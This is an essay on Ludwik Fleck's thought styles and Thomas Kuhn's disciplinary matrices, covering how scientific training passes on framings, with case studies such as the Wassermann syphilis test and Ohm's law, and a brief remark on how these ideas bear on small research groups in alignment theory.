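# Thought Styles and Disciplinary Matrices: How Research Training Passes On Framings

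## What Fleck and Kuhn claimed about scientific training

In the philosophy of science, Ludwik Fleck used the term *thought style* and Thomas Kuhn used *disciplinary matrix* for what members of a research community share beyond the facts in their textbooks. They share a sense of what deserves attention and what would count as an answer. Both men held that newcomers absorb most of this during training, usually without anyone stating it explicitly.

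In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) imagines an observer who has learned Aristotle's physics watching a stone swing on a chain. In that physics, heavy bodies move by their own nature toward rest at a low place, so the observer sees the stone as falling while the chain hinders it. This observer would ask how heavy the stone is, how high someone lifted it and how long it takes to come to rest. Galileo instead saw a body that almost repeats the same motion forever. He measured the stone's weight, the length of the chain, the angle of the swing and the time each swing takes, and he looked for laws connecting them.

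Kuhn calls the Aristotelian description of a swinging stone just as accurate as Galileo's, and notes that Galileo's way of looking led him to see too much regularity. Galileo reported that a swing takes the same time whatever its width, even at 90° from the vertical, where it really takes about 18 percent longer than a small swing. Kuhn concedes that the Aristotelians left no discussions of swinging stones, so the example is partly invented. They did discuss falling stones. Aristotle measured a fall by its whole distance and whole time, and thought of distance as what remained before the stopping point. Later medieval scholars, whose theory of motion Galileo learned as a student, measured distance from the start.

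### A microbiologist and a physicist

Fleck (1896–1961) was a microbiologist in Lwów, then a Polish city and now Lviv in Ukraine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, he ran a private laboratory and did his research outside university circles. His book, whose English title is *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*, came out in German in 1935. The fact is the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis, and Fleck traced the muddled collective work that produced it. During the war the Germans deported him to Auschwitz and then Buchenwald, where he did bacteriological work as a prisoner. He survived, became a professor in Lublin and emigrated to Israel in 1957. The book had meanwhile been almost forgotten. Its publisher sold no copies between 1962 and 1966, then pulped the remaining 258.

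Kuhn (1922–1996) took his doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1949. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he began reading old scientific texts for a course he taught to humanities students. Aristotle's physics bewildered him, then more or less suddenly made sense once he stopped reading it in the light of later science. He moved to the history of science and published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. He added a long postscript, dated 1969, to the second edition and published an essay, *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, in 1974.

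The central idea of Kuhn's 1962 book came out of a year he spent among social scientists, in 1958–59. They argued openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. Physicists and chemists mostly do not, though Kuhn doubted that they have firmer answers to such questions. He traced the difference to what he called paradigms, achievements that for a time give a community its model problems and solutions. People trained on the same models have little reason to argue about which problems and methods are legitimate.

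Kuhn already knew Fleck's book by then. In the foreword he wrote for its English translation in 1976, published in Spanish as *Prólogo* (2010), he recalls reading it in 1949 or early 1950. He had found the title in a footnote by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, and it attracted him because facts are not supposed to have a genesis or a development. In the preface to *Structure*, he says the book "anticipates many of my own ideas". Kuhn could not say exactly what he took from it. His German was rusty, the medicine was unfamiliar, and he had thought of scientific revolutions at least a year earlier. He credits Fleck with reassuring him and, very probably, with helping him see that his problem had a sociological side. The agreement between the two men is therefore some evidence, though weaker than if Kuhn had never read the book.

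### The basic terms

Fleck defined a *thought collective* as a community of people who exchange ideas. It may last for a single conversation, in which people say things that none of them would have thought of alone, or for generations, as a church does. A developed collective has an *esoteric circle* of specialists and a much wider *exoteric circle* of people who take their ideas from the specialists. In physics, researchers form the esoteric circle, and the exoteric circle includes schoolteachers, engineers and readers of popular science.

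The collective's *thought style* is its shared readiness to perceive and think in a certain direction, with its own problems, methods and judgements it treats as self-evident. Fleck's example was syphilis. Some physicians defined it as a "carnal scourge", which included gonorrhoea and other venereal diseases, while others defined it as the disease that responds to mercury. If a patient takes mercury and gets worse, a physician with the first definition learns that mercury sometimes aggravates the scourge, while a physician with the second learns that this patient does not have syphilis. Fleck called what the collective brings to the case, here the definition, the *active* element of knowledge. He called the result that necessarily follows the *passive* element. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another of his examples, in which chemists agree to set the atomic weight of oxygen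 at 16 and that of hydrogen then has to be 1.008.

Kuhn's *disciplinary matrix* is everything a scientific community shares that explains why its members understand one another easily and mostly agree in their professional judgements. It includes formulas such as f = ma, which Kuhn called *symbolic generalizations*, along with models, values and exemplars. Scientists can share a matrix without agreeing about what the world is made of. Kuhn points out that chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century all used Dalton's rules for how elements combine by weight but disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist.

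An *exemplar* is a concrete solved problem that a community uses to teach newcomers how to see and solve others. The philosopher K. Brad Wray, in a study guide to the book (*Thomas Kuhn The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*), gives Kepler's orbit of Mars as an example. Kepler described the orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, where the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Astronomers then used his solution as a model for other planets, moons and comets, and each new case took some ingenuity because the parameters differed. Students who work through enough such problems acquire *tacit knowledge*, Kuhn's term, borrowed from Michael Polanyi, for knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words.

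In one researcher's work, all this amounts to a *framing*, an everyday word for the assumptions the researcher starts from, and seldom states, about what a problem is, what it involves and what would solve it. The Aristotelian and Galileo frame the swinging stone differently, so the Aristotelian asks when it will come to rest and Galileo asks how long a swing takes. Each question has a *presupposition*, a statement that must be true for the question to have a true answer. The Aristotelian's question presupposes that the stone will stop. Galileo's presupposes that there is a single duration to find, which is false for wide swings that gradually die down.

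### Why Kuhn split the word "paradigm"

In 1962 Kuhn used *paradigm* for both the matrix and the exemplar, and readers complained. One of them, Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, whose paper *The Nature of a Paradigm* appeared in 1970, drew up a partial index of the book. Kuhn gives her tally as at least twenty-two usages, from "a concrete scientific achievement" to a "characteristic set of beliefs and preconceptions". He put most of the variety down to loose writing. Newton's laws, for instance, were sometimes a paradigm and sometimes part of one. But he admitted that two meanings would remain however much he edited. He now used "disciplinary matrix" for all the commitments of a group and "exemplar" for one kind of commitment, the solved problem that serves as a model.

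Kuhn's original use of "paradigm" was also circular, because he defined a paradigm as what the members of a scientific community share and a scientific community as a set of people who share a paradigm. To fix this, he proposed identifying the community first, by looking at who attends the same small conferences, who sends drafts to whom and who cites whom, before asking what its members have in common. He expected to find groups of perhaps a hundred people, sometimes significantly fewer. He added that a revolution could happen inside a community of fewer than twenty-five people and go unnoticed outside it.

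Kuhn thought the exemplar was the deeper of the two ideas because it explains how researchers can work in harmony without agreeing on any set of rules. Masterman also thought the exemplar was what made his notion of a paradigm original, since a paradigm can function "when the theory is not there". Separating exemplars from the matrix also helps anyone who wants to test these claims. The claim that students absorb a whole matrix is broad and hard to pin down, but an experimenter can check whether they solve new problems by likening them to old ones.

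### Where the two accounts differ

Fleck and Kuhn disagree most about how stable a framing remains as training passes it on. In Fleck's account it is always changing, even as students learn it. Each discovery alters the whole system a little, and ideas shift in meaning as they pass from one person to the next, because nobody understands a thought exactly as the speaker meant it. After enough small misunderstandings, a collective has a style that none of its members intended.

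Kuhn described science as long periods of stability interrupted by sharp breaks. During *normal science*, his term for research that solves puzzles within an accepted matrix, scientists leave the matrix alone and ignore or explain away results that do not fit it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they lose confidence in the matrix only when especially troublesome misfits pile up, and their search for a revised one may then end in a revolution. Most students would therefore learn much the same thing as their teachers did, while a few would train shortly before a revolution in their field.

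Fleck and Kuhn differ less on overlapping membership than they first appear to. Fleck held that almost everyone belongs to many thought collectives at once. A scientist might also be a churchgoer, a party member and a mountain climber, and the thought styles of these groups usually differ too much to conflict. Kuhn's 1962 book focuses on one discipline at a time, but by 1969 he was writing that individual scientists, "particularly the ablest", usually belong to several groups, and that small revolutions occur regularly.

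Kuhn also disagreed with Fleck about why a thought style has such a strong hold on people. In his foreword, he complained that Fleck's thought collective behaves too much like one large mind, and that some of Fleck's phrases suggest people would see correctly if social pressure eased. He preferred passages in which the collective gives its members something closer to Kant's categories, the conditions for having any thoughts on the matter at all. If social pressure maintains the style, a student who leaves the group should lose its framing fairly soon, but if Kuhn's reading is right, leaving changes little until the student has learned another way to think.

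### Three versions of the claim

Fleck and Kuhn each made claims about what training does, some much stronger than others, and evidence for a weaker claim often does not support a stronger one.

Fleck and Kuhn both held the weak version of the claim, that training shapes what researchers notice and which problems they choose. It would be odd if this were false, since training is largely meant to teach people what to look for. The interesting question is how large the effect is.

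The middle version adds that researchers are mostly unaware of it. Fleck wrote that the individual is "never, or hardly ever, conscious of the prevailing thought style". He also compared papers Wassermann wrote at different times with Wassermann's later memories, and found that after fifteen years Wassermann remembered a winding search as a straight path to a goal. Kuhn thought scientists "little better than laymen at characterizing the established bases of their field". In one of his examples, an investigator asked an eminent chemist and a distinguished physicist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule, and both answered without hesitation. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum. The story proves little, since Kuhn heard it by word of mouth and it involves only two people, but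 their lack of hesitation is what we would expect if the middle version were right.

The strong version of the claim is that researchers cannot grasp or fairly judge alternatives while they hold the framing. Fleck comes close to saying this outright. He wrote that a thought style almost always exerts "an absolutely compulsive force" on a member's thinking, and that someone else's style looks like free fantasy because only its active elements are visible from outside. His remedy was to teach the outsider the style from the beginning, as one teaches a child. Kuhn called the obstacle *incommensurability*, the lack of a common measure between two bodies of thought whose terms, problems or standards differ. In 1962 he went as far as saying that scientists work in a different world after a revolution.

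Many critics took Kuhn to mean that rivals cannot talk to each other at all, which he denied in the postscript. Rivals still share everyday language and most of their scientific language, so they can act as translators by finding the words that cause the trouble and learning to predict what the other side would say. Good reasons can persuade them, even though nothing in such a debate amounts to a proof. But translation does not guarantee that anyone will feel at home in the new view. Kuhn's example is the physicist who meets relativity in middle age and accepts the case for it, but goes on using it like a foreigner. That physicist can understand and judge the alternative, so Kuhn had by then given up the strong version as stated here. The physicist also knows which old habits are in the way, which shows that someone can be stuck in a framing and still be aware of it.

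The strong version also fits badly with what Fleck and Kuhn themselves achieved. Fleck explained the carnal scourge to readers in 1935, and Kuhn learned to follow Aristotle despite his training in modern physics. A defender can answer that both men had to work hard at it and that most scientists never try. But that reply concedes that a trained scientist can reach the alternative, which the strong version denies.

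### Why the ideas come up in alignment theory

*Alignment theory* is the conceptual and mathematical part of research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, and its practitioners work largely without experiments. Small groups have formed around a few mentors, so one person's framing of the problem can spread widely. Theorists working from arguments get fewer warnings that a framing is wrong than physicists do, who can expect trouble with their apparatus sooner or later. The groups also use many private terms. Fleck thought that technical terms carry a "specific thought-charm" beyond their definitions, and that mastering them works as an initiation. By 1969 Kuhn had come to think that even in a *pre-paradigmatic* field, one with no shared disciplinary matrix yet, the members of each competing school share the elements of a paradigm, which they can pass on to their students.

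## How a newcomer acquires a thought style

Fleck described entry into a science as an initiation that moves from popular books to textbooks to supervised laboratory work. People who complete it see things that outsiders miss, and in his view they also find it hard to see anything else. His main evidence was the history of a blood test for syphilis. He knew such tests from his own laboratory, but later historians have criticized his account.

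### From popular books to the laboratory bench

Most future scientists first meet their subject in popular books. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Fleck, these books use everyday language, leave out the complications that specialists face daily and address the public with authority. They use "it is a fact that" where a journal article would use "it seems that". Readers learn little that they will need in the laboratory, but they form an idea of what scientific knowledge is. Fleck wrote that "social distance transforms the author from a creator to a discoverer". To these readers, a result that a group of people reached through argument looks like something that was there all along.

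Specialists leave out doubts even when they write to people in closely related fields. Löwy (2016), in *Fleck the Public Health Expert*, retells Fleck's example of a bacteriologist who examines a throat swab from a sick child. The bacteriologist reports to the family doctor that the specimen shows numerous small rods like diphtheria bacilli and that they grew into a typical culture, which leaves the doctor surer of the diagnosis than the bacteriologist is. To another bacteriologist, the same person would describe the organisms in more detail and say only that they are probably diphtheria bacilli, partly because they came from a sick child's throat.

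Newcomers next learn from textbooks. Researchers at the front of a field publish provisional claims that often do not fit together. Specialists with a broader view select the useful ones, adjust them to one another and write the textbook. Students therefore learn a system of interdependent definitions and seldom hear about the claims the specialists left out. Engler, Renn and Schemmel, in *Ludwik Fleck, Entstehung und Entwicklung einer wissenschaftlichen Tatsache*, quote a 1933 letter from Fleck to Moritz Schlick, the head of the Vienna Circle of philosophers. Fleck rejects the doctrine that all knowledge stems from sense impressions, arguing that most of it comes from textbooks. He adds that schools have rammed physics down everyone's throats so thoroughly that it makes poor material for studying how knowledge arises, which was one of his reasons for writing about syphilis.

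Neither kind of book can give a newcomer practice. Stump, in *The Role of Skill in Experimentation*, quotes Fleck's remark that the published reports on the syphilis test describe only a relation between the disease and a property of the blood. Fleck cared more about the laboratory experience gained by August Wassermann, who led the work, and by his pupils and their pupils. Every newcomer had to acquire this experience again. Beginners who diluted an extract too quickly or too slowly got irregular results. Even a skilled new colleague could upset a team's results, because its members had to work together almost like an orchestra.

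Fleck called this introduction dogmatic, partly because of the books' confident tone but also because newcomers cannot check the first things they hear. A field's terms get their meaning from its other terms, and pointing at an example does not help people who cannot yet pick it out. Newcomers have to accept a good deal before they can judge any of it, and by then they have also absorbed the field's standards for judging.

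He concluded from this that the expert is someone "who can no longer escape the bonds of tradition". But Engler and colleagues quote another passage from the same book, in which initiation by others merely opens the door, and personal experience then gives a researcher the capacity for "active and independent cognition". The two passages are hard to reconcile. If experience makes researchers more independent, training should have a stronger hold on students than on veterans, but the remark about experts suggests the reverse.

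### Why a specialist sees a form and a layperson sees chaos

Fleck (1986) thought that a researcher told only to look, and to look well, would be as good as blind. His essay *Scientific observation and perception in general*, first published in 1935, opens with a contrary view he takes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, that a researcher with unlimited time would need no other instruction.

A layperson asked to describe what is under a microscope will give a long answer that includes accidental details and leaves out what a bacteriologist would mention first. Fleck thought the most accurate summary of this person's experience would be "I have a chaos". Looking harder would not help, because the layperson does not know which differences matter.

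Specialists learn to recognise a thing by going through many examples of it and of things that resemble it. Medical students learn the symptoms of one disease alongside those of similar diseases. Their teachers also tell them what the disease is, how it usually progresses and what makes it better or worse. After enough of this training, they see a bacillus directly, without having to work it out from spots and lines. Fleck compared this to reading, since anyone used to the Latin alphabet recognises the letter A in a great many shapes but cannot say how.

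Skill of this kind does not carry over to new material, so specialists who turn to an unfamiliar phenomenon are back in the layperson's position. Their early papers are full of comparisons with things they already know, and of warnings that the comparisons are unreliable. Once the community has settled on a form, the comparisons disappear and researchers simply report what they observed.

Specialists in neighbouring fields also see different things in the same patient. In Löwy's summary of Fleck, a bacteriologist misses changes in the skin that are evident to a dermatologist, the dermatologist cannot recognise typical bacteria in the patient's blood, and both overlook a change of mood that is obvious to a psychiatrist. Fleck also held that learning one way of seeing often makes people lose another, because the brain can learn only so many patterns. The example does not show this, since a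 bacteriologist who misses a rash may never have trained on rashes. Better evidence would be a bacteriologist who retrained as a dermatologist and then could no longer recognise bacilli.

### Active and passive elements

Even if training teaches people which forms to see, a community is not free to see whatever it likes. Fleck's distinction between active and passive elements explains why. Chemists who set the atomic weight of oxygen at 16 got 1.008 for hydrogen. If they had set hydrogen at 1 instead, oxygen would have come out at about 15.87. The numbers depend on which value chemists agree to fix, but the ratio between them does not, and Fleck counted that ratio as passive.

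The definitions of syphilis work in a similar way, with messier results. Besides the carnal scourge and the disease that responds to mercury, nineteenth-century medicine had a third definition, a set of typical symptoms, which picked out yet another group of patients. Physicians supplied each definition, but they did not decide what they would then find among their patients.

Fleck did not think physicians could choose a definition of syphilis the way chemists could choose oxygen's atomic weight, more or less at will, because definitions develop together with the rest of a thought style and accepting one can rule out another. The historian Henk van den Belt supports this view in his thesis, *Spirochaetes, serology, and salvarsan* (1997), which confirms that culture helped form the modern concept of syphilis and follows up Fleck's suggestion that moral concerns played a part. The thesis also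 compares syphilis with closely related tropical diseases that are not sexually transmitted, to show that doctors need not have made venereal infection so central.

The distinction gets harder to apply as the examples get more complicated. Fleck counted the use of alcohol to prepare extracts for the syphilis test as an active element, and the usefulness of those extracts as a passive one. He also wrote that nobody can completely separate the two. Stump thinks this makes the distinction useless, since a passive element that nobody can isolate cannot explain what makes science objective. Harwood (1986), in *Ludwik Fleck and the Sociology of Knowledge*, sees the two terms as little more than sociological names for "subjective" and "objective".

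Both objections have some force, but the atomic weights suggest a partial answer. You can change the convention and see what stays the same, even without isolating the passive part. Students seldom get to do this. They find 16 and 1.008 in the same column, and the table doesn't show that chemists chose the first number and had to measure the second.

### The Wassermann reaction

For centuries people had believed that syphilis fouls the blood. Fleck called such vague old notions *proto-ideas* and thought they often give research its first direction. Public pressure drove the research on syphilis. People saw the disease as shameful and wanted something done about it, and the German government organised research teams, partly to outdo other countries' scientists. Fleck claimed that tuberculosis research had no comparable success because people thought of tuberculosis as romantic and pressed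 less hard for results, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this controversial.

Wassermann and his co-workers published their test in 1906. Zalc points out in *Some comments on Fleck's interpretation of the bordet-wassermann reaction* (1986) that their contribution was to apply to syphilis a procedure that Bordet and Gengou had set up a few years earlier. The procedure depends on *complement*, a component of blood that gets used up when antibodies bind to their target, the *antigen*. A laboratory worker mixes a sample that may contain antigen with antibodies against it, or a sample that may contain antibodies with their antigen, and then adds red blood cells and antibodies against those cells. If complement is left over, the red cells burst. If they stay whole, the first reaction has used up the complement, and the result is positive.

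Wassermann was mainly looking for antigen, and the early results were excellent. Of 69 extracts from syphilitic patients, 64 tested positive, and all 14 extracts from people without syphilis tested negative. Later workers could not reproduce this. Looking for antibodies gave a positive result in barely 15 to 20 percent of confirmed cases, so Wassermann played down that version. Yet it became the test doctors used, with 70 to 90 percent positive results in later statistics. Fleck could not say who had improved the test or when. Many people had varied the quantities, tried alcohol in place of water and changed the cutoff between positive and negative readings. He compared them to radio operators tuning their sets until a signal comes through.

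Within about two years they also found that extracts of healthy tissue, even of beef heart, could replace the syphilitic extract. The test therefore could not depend on antibodies that bind only to the syphilis microbe, as Wassermann had assumed. Serologists kept using it because it still distinguished most people with syphilis from people without it.

Fleck took the difficulty of reproducing these results as proof that all knowledge depends on society. Stump replies that it shows a dependence on skill instead. Experimenters built the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, because they thought electricity was a fluid that a jar could hold. The jar still worked after physicists gave up the fluid theory, and serologists likewise kept their technique after its theory had failed. Some of what an apprentice learns at the bench can therefore survive a change of thought style.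 Fleck obscures this by using "thought style" to cover theories, social pressures and manual skills alike.

Van den Belt's main complaint is that Fleck left out the doctors who treated syphilis. Serologists needed to win these doctors over, but a test result that agreed with a doctor's diagnosis added nothing new, and one that disagreed made the test look unreliable. According to *Spirochaetes, serology, and salvarsan*, serologists solved this problem by working with the doctors, and in the process they changed both how they ran the test and what a positive result meant. This account explains some of what Fleck had left a mystery.

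Van den Belt makes a stronger case against Fleck's claim about memory. Fleck cited Wassermann's recollection of a straight path to the goal as evidence that scientists lose track of how their own thinking has changed. But in 1921 Wassermann was publicly quarrelling with Carl Bruck, a former collaborator, and Eduard Weil, a former critic, over who had invented the test. Someone who wants credit for an invention has a reason to say he planned it all along. Wassermann may have sincerely misremembered, but statements he made during the quarrel cannot show that he did.

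Eva Hedfors doubts that Fleck was competent to write this history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks he took his main ideas from a debate about relativity and quantum physics in the journal *Die Naturwissenschaften* around 1930 and, lacking the education to write about physics, looked for medical episodes that illustrated them. If so, he already held the theory when he chose the case, which makes the case weaker evidence for it. The dates count partly against Hedfors, because Fleck's 1927 paper on medical thinking already contains the terms "thought style" and "incommensurability". Löwy suggests that his ideas came from moving between basic research and routine hospital work. Even so, the history is a single case that Fleck chose himself.

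Fleck's account of an indirect path to the test still holds. Wassermann's group started from a false assumption, pursued the less promising half of its results, and ended up with a test that worked for reasons nobody had foreseen.

### How a thought style survives contrary evidence

People with this training will eventually encounter results that do not fit what they were taught. Fleck described several ways they respond, usually without intending to defend what they learned.

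- They may find the contradiction unthinkable. For physicians who define syphilis as the disease that mercury cures, "mercury does not cure this patient's syphilis" makes no sense, and a colleague who says it seems not to know what the word means.
- They may fail to see it. Fleck claimed that nobody could have discovered spermatozoa just by looking through a microscope, and that people noticed these freely moving cells only once absolute monarchy was falling and individual freedom of movement had become a popular idea. This is hard to believe. Dutch microscopists reported spermatozoa in 1677, soon after they had lenses good enough to show them, while Louis XIV ruled France.
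- They may keep quiet about it. Physicists knew for decades that Mercury does not move as Newton's mechanics requires. According to Fleck, they told the general public only when the discrepancy had become evidence for Einstein's general theory of relativity.
- They may explain it away. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that undiscovered matter near the Sun was disturbing Mercury, and astronomers spent years looking for a planet there. Newspapers followed the search, so the silence was less complete than Fleck thought.
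- They may see confirmations that do not exist. Harwood describes an essay in which Fleck recalled a team in the laboratory at Buchenwald whose members knew no bacteriology. They convinced themselves that their findings were sound, and it took particular events to wear that certainty down.

Scientists certainly do these things, but if every response to an awkward result counts as protecting the thought style, no behaviour could count as evidence against Fleck. Le Verrier's proposal was also reasonable. In 1846 he had explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus in the same way, and astronomers had found Neptune close to where he told them to look. People also did eventually change their minds in the Mercury and Buchenwald cases.

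### Shared mood, and whom a collective answers to

Newcomers also take on what Fleck called a collective mood, which includes fellowship with colleagues and some contempt for outsiders, such as scientists' disdain for astrologers. In Fleck's view, this mood holds the collective together and makes its members ready to notice and value the same things. Newcomers pick it up partly from technical words, which work as slogans as well as names. They are unlikely to notice that they have it, because when everyone in a group feels the same way about something, they call that shared feeling freedom from emotion.

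The mood depends on how specialists relate to the wider public. Where the elite dominates, as in most religious collectives, it isolates itself, demands obedience and restricts admission. Its members test claims against the words of a master or saviour in the distant past, so they can follow the revealed principles more or less well but cannot add a fundamentally new one. Where the public dominates, specialists try to earn its trust by promising to serve the common good. Fleck put science in this second group. Anyone who meets the intellectual standards may join, all researchers have equal rights in principle, and the test of a claim is whether everybody can recognise it. He thought the ideal of objective truth grew out of this respect for an imaginary "anybody".

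This is hard to reconcile with his account of a dogmatic education, and he saw at least part of the difficulty. In practice, people who miss the necessary schooling before adulthood almost never become scientists, so the "anybody" who may check a result has usually been through the initiation. The public's approval is also a weaker check than it seems, because laypeople repeat opinions they took on trust from specialists, who then hear them as independent support.

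Harwood complains that Fleck's account stays very abstract because Fleck never examined how the bacteriologists he wrote about were actually organised. Fleck also applied "thought style" to the whole of modern science, to single disciplines and even to individual researchers, so broadly that it meant little more than "presupposition". Harwood's more serious objection is that Fleck says the style coerces its members but also that they keep renegotiating what it means. If they do renegotiate it, the coercion must come from the other members. This correction is useful for studying training, because an observer can watch a supervisor correct a student but cannot directly observe coercion by a style.

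Van den Belt adds that it makes sense to speak of a thought style only where there is a different one to compare it with. Some serologists believed that every disease has its own microbe and every microbe its own antibody, while their rivals thought in terms of unity and gradual transitions. *Spirochaetes, serology, and salvarsan* partly attributes the first group's dominance to the power of the circle around Robert Koch and Paul Ehrlich in German medicine around 1900. Students trained under that circle may have had few chances to learn the alternative, however open-minded they were.

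### Is truth relative to a thought style?

Fleck denied that he was a relativist. Relativists, as he understood them, hold that the same thought can be true for one person and false for another, and he thought this never happens. If both people belong to the same collective, the thought is true for both or false for both. If they belong to different collectives, they are not thinking the same thought.

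This leaves most of the relativism in place. Fleck also wrote that science in his day was no closer to an objective picture of the world than it had been a century before. Löwy raises a difficult case for Fleck's view of truth. A person might work within one thought style in the morning, where a statement counts as true, and within another in the afternoon, where it counts as false. Fleck's own jobs required something like this. If one person can understand both statements and see that they concern the same patient, calling them different thoughts seems to dodge the disagreement.

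Some critics also accuse Fleck of contradicting himself. He called Wassermann's belief in a specific reaction "completely mistaken", and it is not obvious how serologists could be mistaken if their own thought style determines what is true. His defenders can point to the passive elements. The serologists' training settled what they would count as an antigen, a control and a positive result, but not how the experiments would come out, and the results contradicted an assumption on which the whole test rested. A community can therefore be wrong by its own standards. Engler and colleagues likewise stress that a fact, for Fleck, begins as a signal of resistance in confused early thinking and only later becomes a form that people perceive directly. They also defend him against the charge of irrationalism, explaining that he called laboratory experience "irrational" because the philosophy of his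 day counted as rational only what logic can justify.

This defence shows that Fleck did not say a community can make something true by believing it, but it does not establish his further claim that facts exist only within a thought style. A realist can accept the whole story of the beef hearts and still say that the resistance came from the blood. The dispute matters little for understanding training, because on either view the serologists' training shaped which experiments they ran but did not determine the results.

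If the critics are right about the history, the weak version of the thesis, that training shapes what researchers notice, is hardly affected. The evidence for it is how specialists learn to see and the practice a test requires, and neither depends on who invented what in 1906. Wassermann would no longer be evidence for the middle version, that researchers are mostly unaware of this influence. The argument that authors remove the doubts before students read the books still supports this version, though it makes unawareness likely without showing how common it is. The strong version, that researchers cannot grasp or fairly judge alternatives, is poorly supported even if Fleck got the history right, because serologists trained to believe in specific antibodies found and reported the evidence against their own test.

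## How a disciplinary matrix decides which problems are legitimate

Kuhn divides the disciplinary matrix into separate parts, whereas Fleck used one broad term. This division makes it easier to see how each part leads researchers to take up some questions and dismiss others. In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn discusses symbolic generalizations, models, values and exemplars, and says the list is not complete.

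### Formulas that are partly definitions

Once a community accepts a formula, its members can calculate from it and argue about the results. Some formulas are simply laws, such as the Joule-Lenz law (H = RI²), in which the heat a current produces in a wire depends on the resistance and the square of the current. Physicists already knew what heat, resistance and current were when they learned this law, so it just added to what they knew. Under Ohm's law (I = V/R), the current through a conductor equals the voltage divided by the resistance. According to Kuhn, this could not have been right if "current" and "resistance" had kept their earlier meanings, so physicists who accepted it had to redefine both words. He thought this was why they strongly resisted Ohm's law but not the Joule-Lenz law.

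People can correct a law bit by bit when measurements go against it, but they cannot correct a definition that way, because measurements cannot contradict it. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn uses an imaginary case to show how much can depend on whether a formula is a law or a definition. A group of physicists measures voltage with one instrument and current with another. A philosopher looks for the rule by which they apply the word "resistance" and finds two that fit everything they have done so far. One defines resistance as voltage divided by current. The other defines it as the reading on a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit that compares an unknown resistance with known ones. Then a skilled experimenter applies higher voltages than anyone has used before and finds that the ratio of voltage to current gradually changes.

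Suppose a sample measures 1,000 ohms on the bridge. Ohm's law predicts that 1,000 volts will drive a current of 1 ampere through it, but the experimenter measures 0.8. Under the bridge rule, the resistance is still 1,000 ohms and Ohm's law fails at high voltage. Under the other rule, resistance is voltage divided by current, so it is now 1,250 ohms and the law holds exactly, as it would have whatever the instruments showed. Kuhn says that deviations from the law are then "unimaginable", and that the experimenter has instead discovered that resistance changes with voltage. Researchers who use the bridge rule will ask what is wrong with the law, while those who use the other rule will ask what high voltage does to the sample.

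Someone who defines resistance as voltage divided by current can still ask whether the ratio stays the same as the voltage rises, so the definition does not make the question impossible to ask. Physicists today ask it about the filament of a light bulb, which they call "non-ohmic" because the ratio changes. But the definition affects where people look for the source of an unexpected result, possibly for years. The physicists in the example may never have chosen between the two rules, since their work did not require a choice before the high-voltage experiment. If so, their students would learn to use the formula without learning how much of it is a definition.

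Kuhn suspected that every scientific revolution involves giving up some generalization that people had treated as partly true by definition. His example is Einstein's claim that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another, which raises the question of whether Einstein discovered a fact about simultaneity or changed what the word means. Kuhn doubted that the people who heard a contradiction in "relativity of simultaneity" were simply wrong.

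### Models, values and exemplars

Models range from working analogies to beliefs about what exists. A physicist can treat an electric circuit as water flowing steadily through pipes without thinking that electricity is water, but the claim that heat is the motion of a body's particles is meant literally. Kuhn thought both kinds of model work in much the same way, by providing the analogies a community allows. These help to settle what its members accept as an explanation, which puzzles they count as unsolved and how much each puzzle matters.

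Kuhn's best illustration is the seventeenth-century view that matter consists of tiny particles that affect one another only by touching. Anyone who held this view needed to know what happens when particles collide, which was then a new subject. Descartes posed the problem and offered a first solution. Huygens, Wren and Wallis improved on it, partly by experimenting with colliding pendulum bobs, and Newton built their results into his laws of motion.

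People who held this view also rejected explanations that appealed to a thing's nature. The Aristotelian account of a falling stone now sounded like a play on words. Molière mocked a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive potency. Many scientists preferred to say that opium particles are round and soothe the nerves they move around. They had no better evidence for this than the doctor had for his explanation, but they accepted this kind of explanation.

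Values are vaguer, and different sciences mostly share the same ones. Scientists want accurate, preferably quantitative predictions, and want theories to be simple, self-consistent and compatible with other accepted theories. Values seldom determine what a researcher asks, but they affect how serious a problem looks. People who share the same values can still disagree about how serious a problem is. Einstein thought the inconsistencies in early quantum theory made normal research impossible, while Bohr expected normal research to resolve them.

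Kuhn considered such disagreements useful. If all scientists treated every misfit as a crisis, research would stop, and if none did, there would be few or no revolutions. Differences of judgement spread the risk across the community. This only works if their judgements actually differ, and scientists who all learned from one teacher how much inconsistency to tolerate may take the same risks.

Exemplars account for the finer differences between specialties. All physicists begin with the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and the orbits of the planets, but later in their training they learn different examples depending on their specialty. Solid-state physicists and field theorists both use the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but they share only its simpler applications.

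During normal science, Kuhn says, researchers often pick problems they can solve with techniques close to the ones they already have. Someone who has worked through a set of solved problems can judge a new question by whether it resembles one of them. Kuhn thought normal research succeeds in large part because researchers are selective in this way, and he warned that focusing too much on useful problems, regardless of how they relate to existing techniques, can hold science back. But this selectiveness may also lead researchers to neglect an important question because nobody has solved anything like it.

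### Problems that disappeared and came back

Kuhn uses history to show that scientific communities change their minds about which problems are legitimate. His examples include the cause of gravity, the qualities of chemical substances and the medium that carries light.

Newton's *Principia* (1687) treated gravity as an attraction between every two particles of matter, however far apart. By the standards of the time, particles could act only by contact, so attraction across empty space was as objectionable as the Aristotelian stone's tendency to fall. Some people rejected Newton's theory for that reason. Others, including Newton, accepted it and looked for a mechanism behind the attraction, which for a while was one of their most challenging problems. Nobody found a mechanism, but the *Principia* was indispensable. By about 1750 almost everyone had come to regard attraction as a basic property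 of matter, like size or shape, and had stopped asking what caused it.

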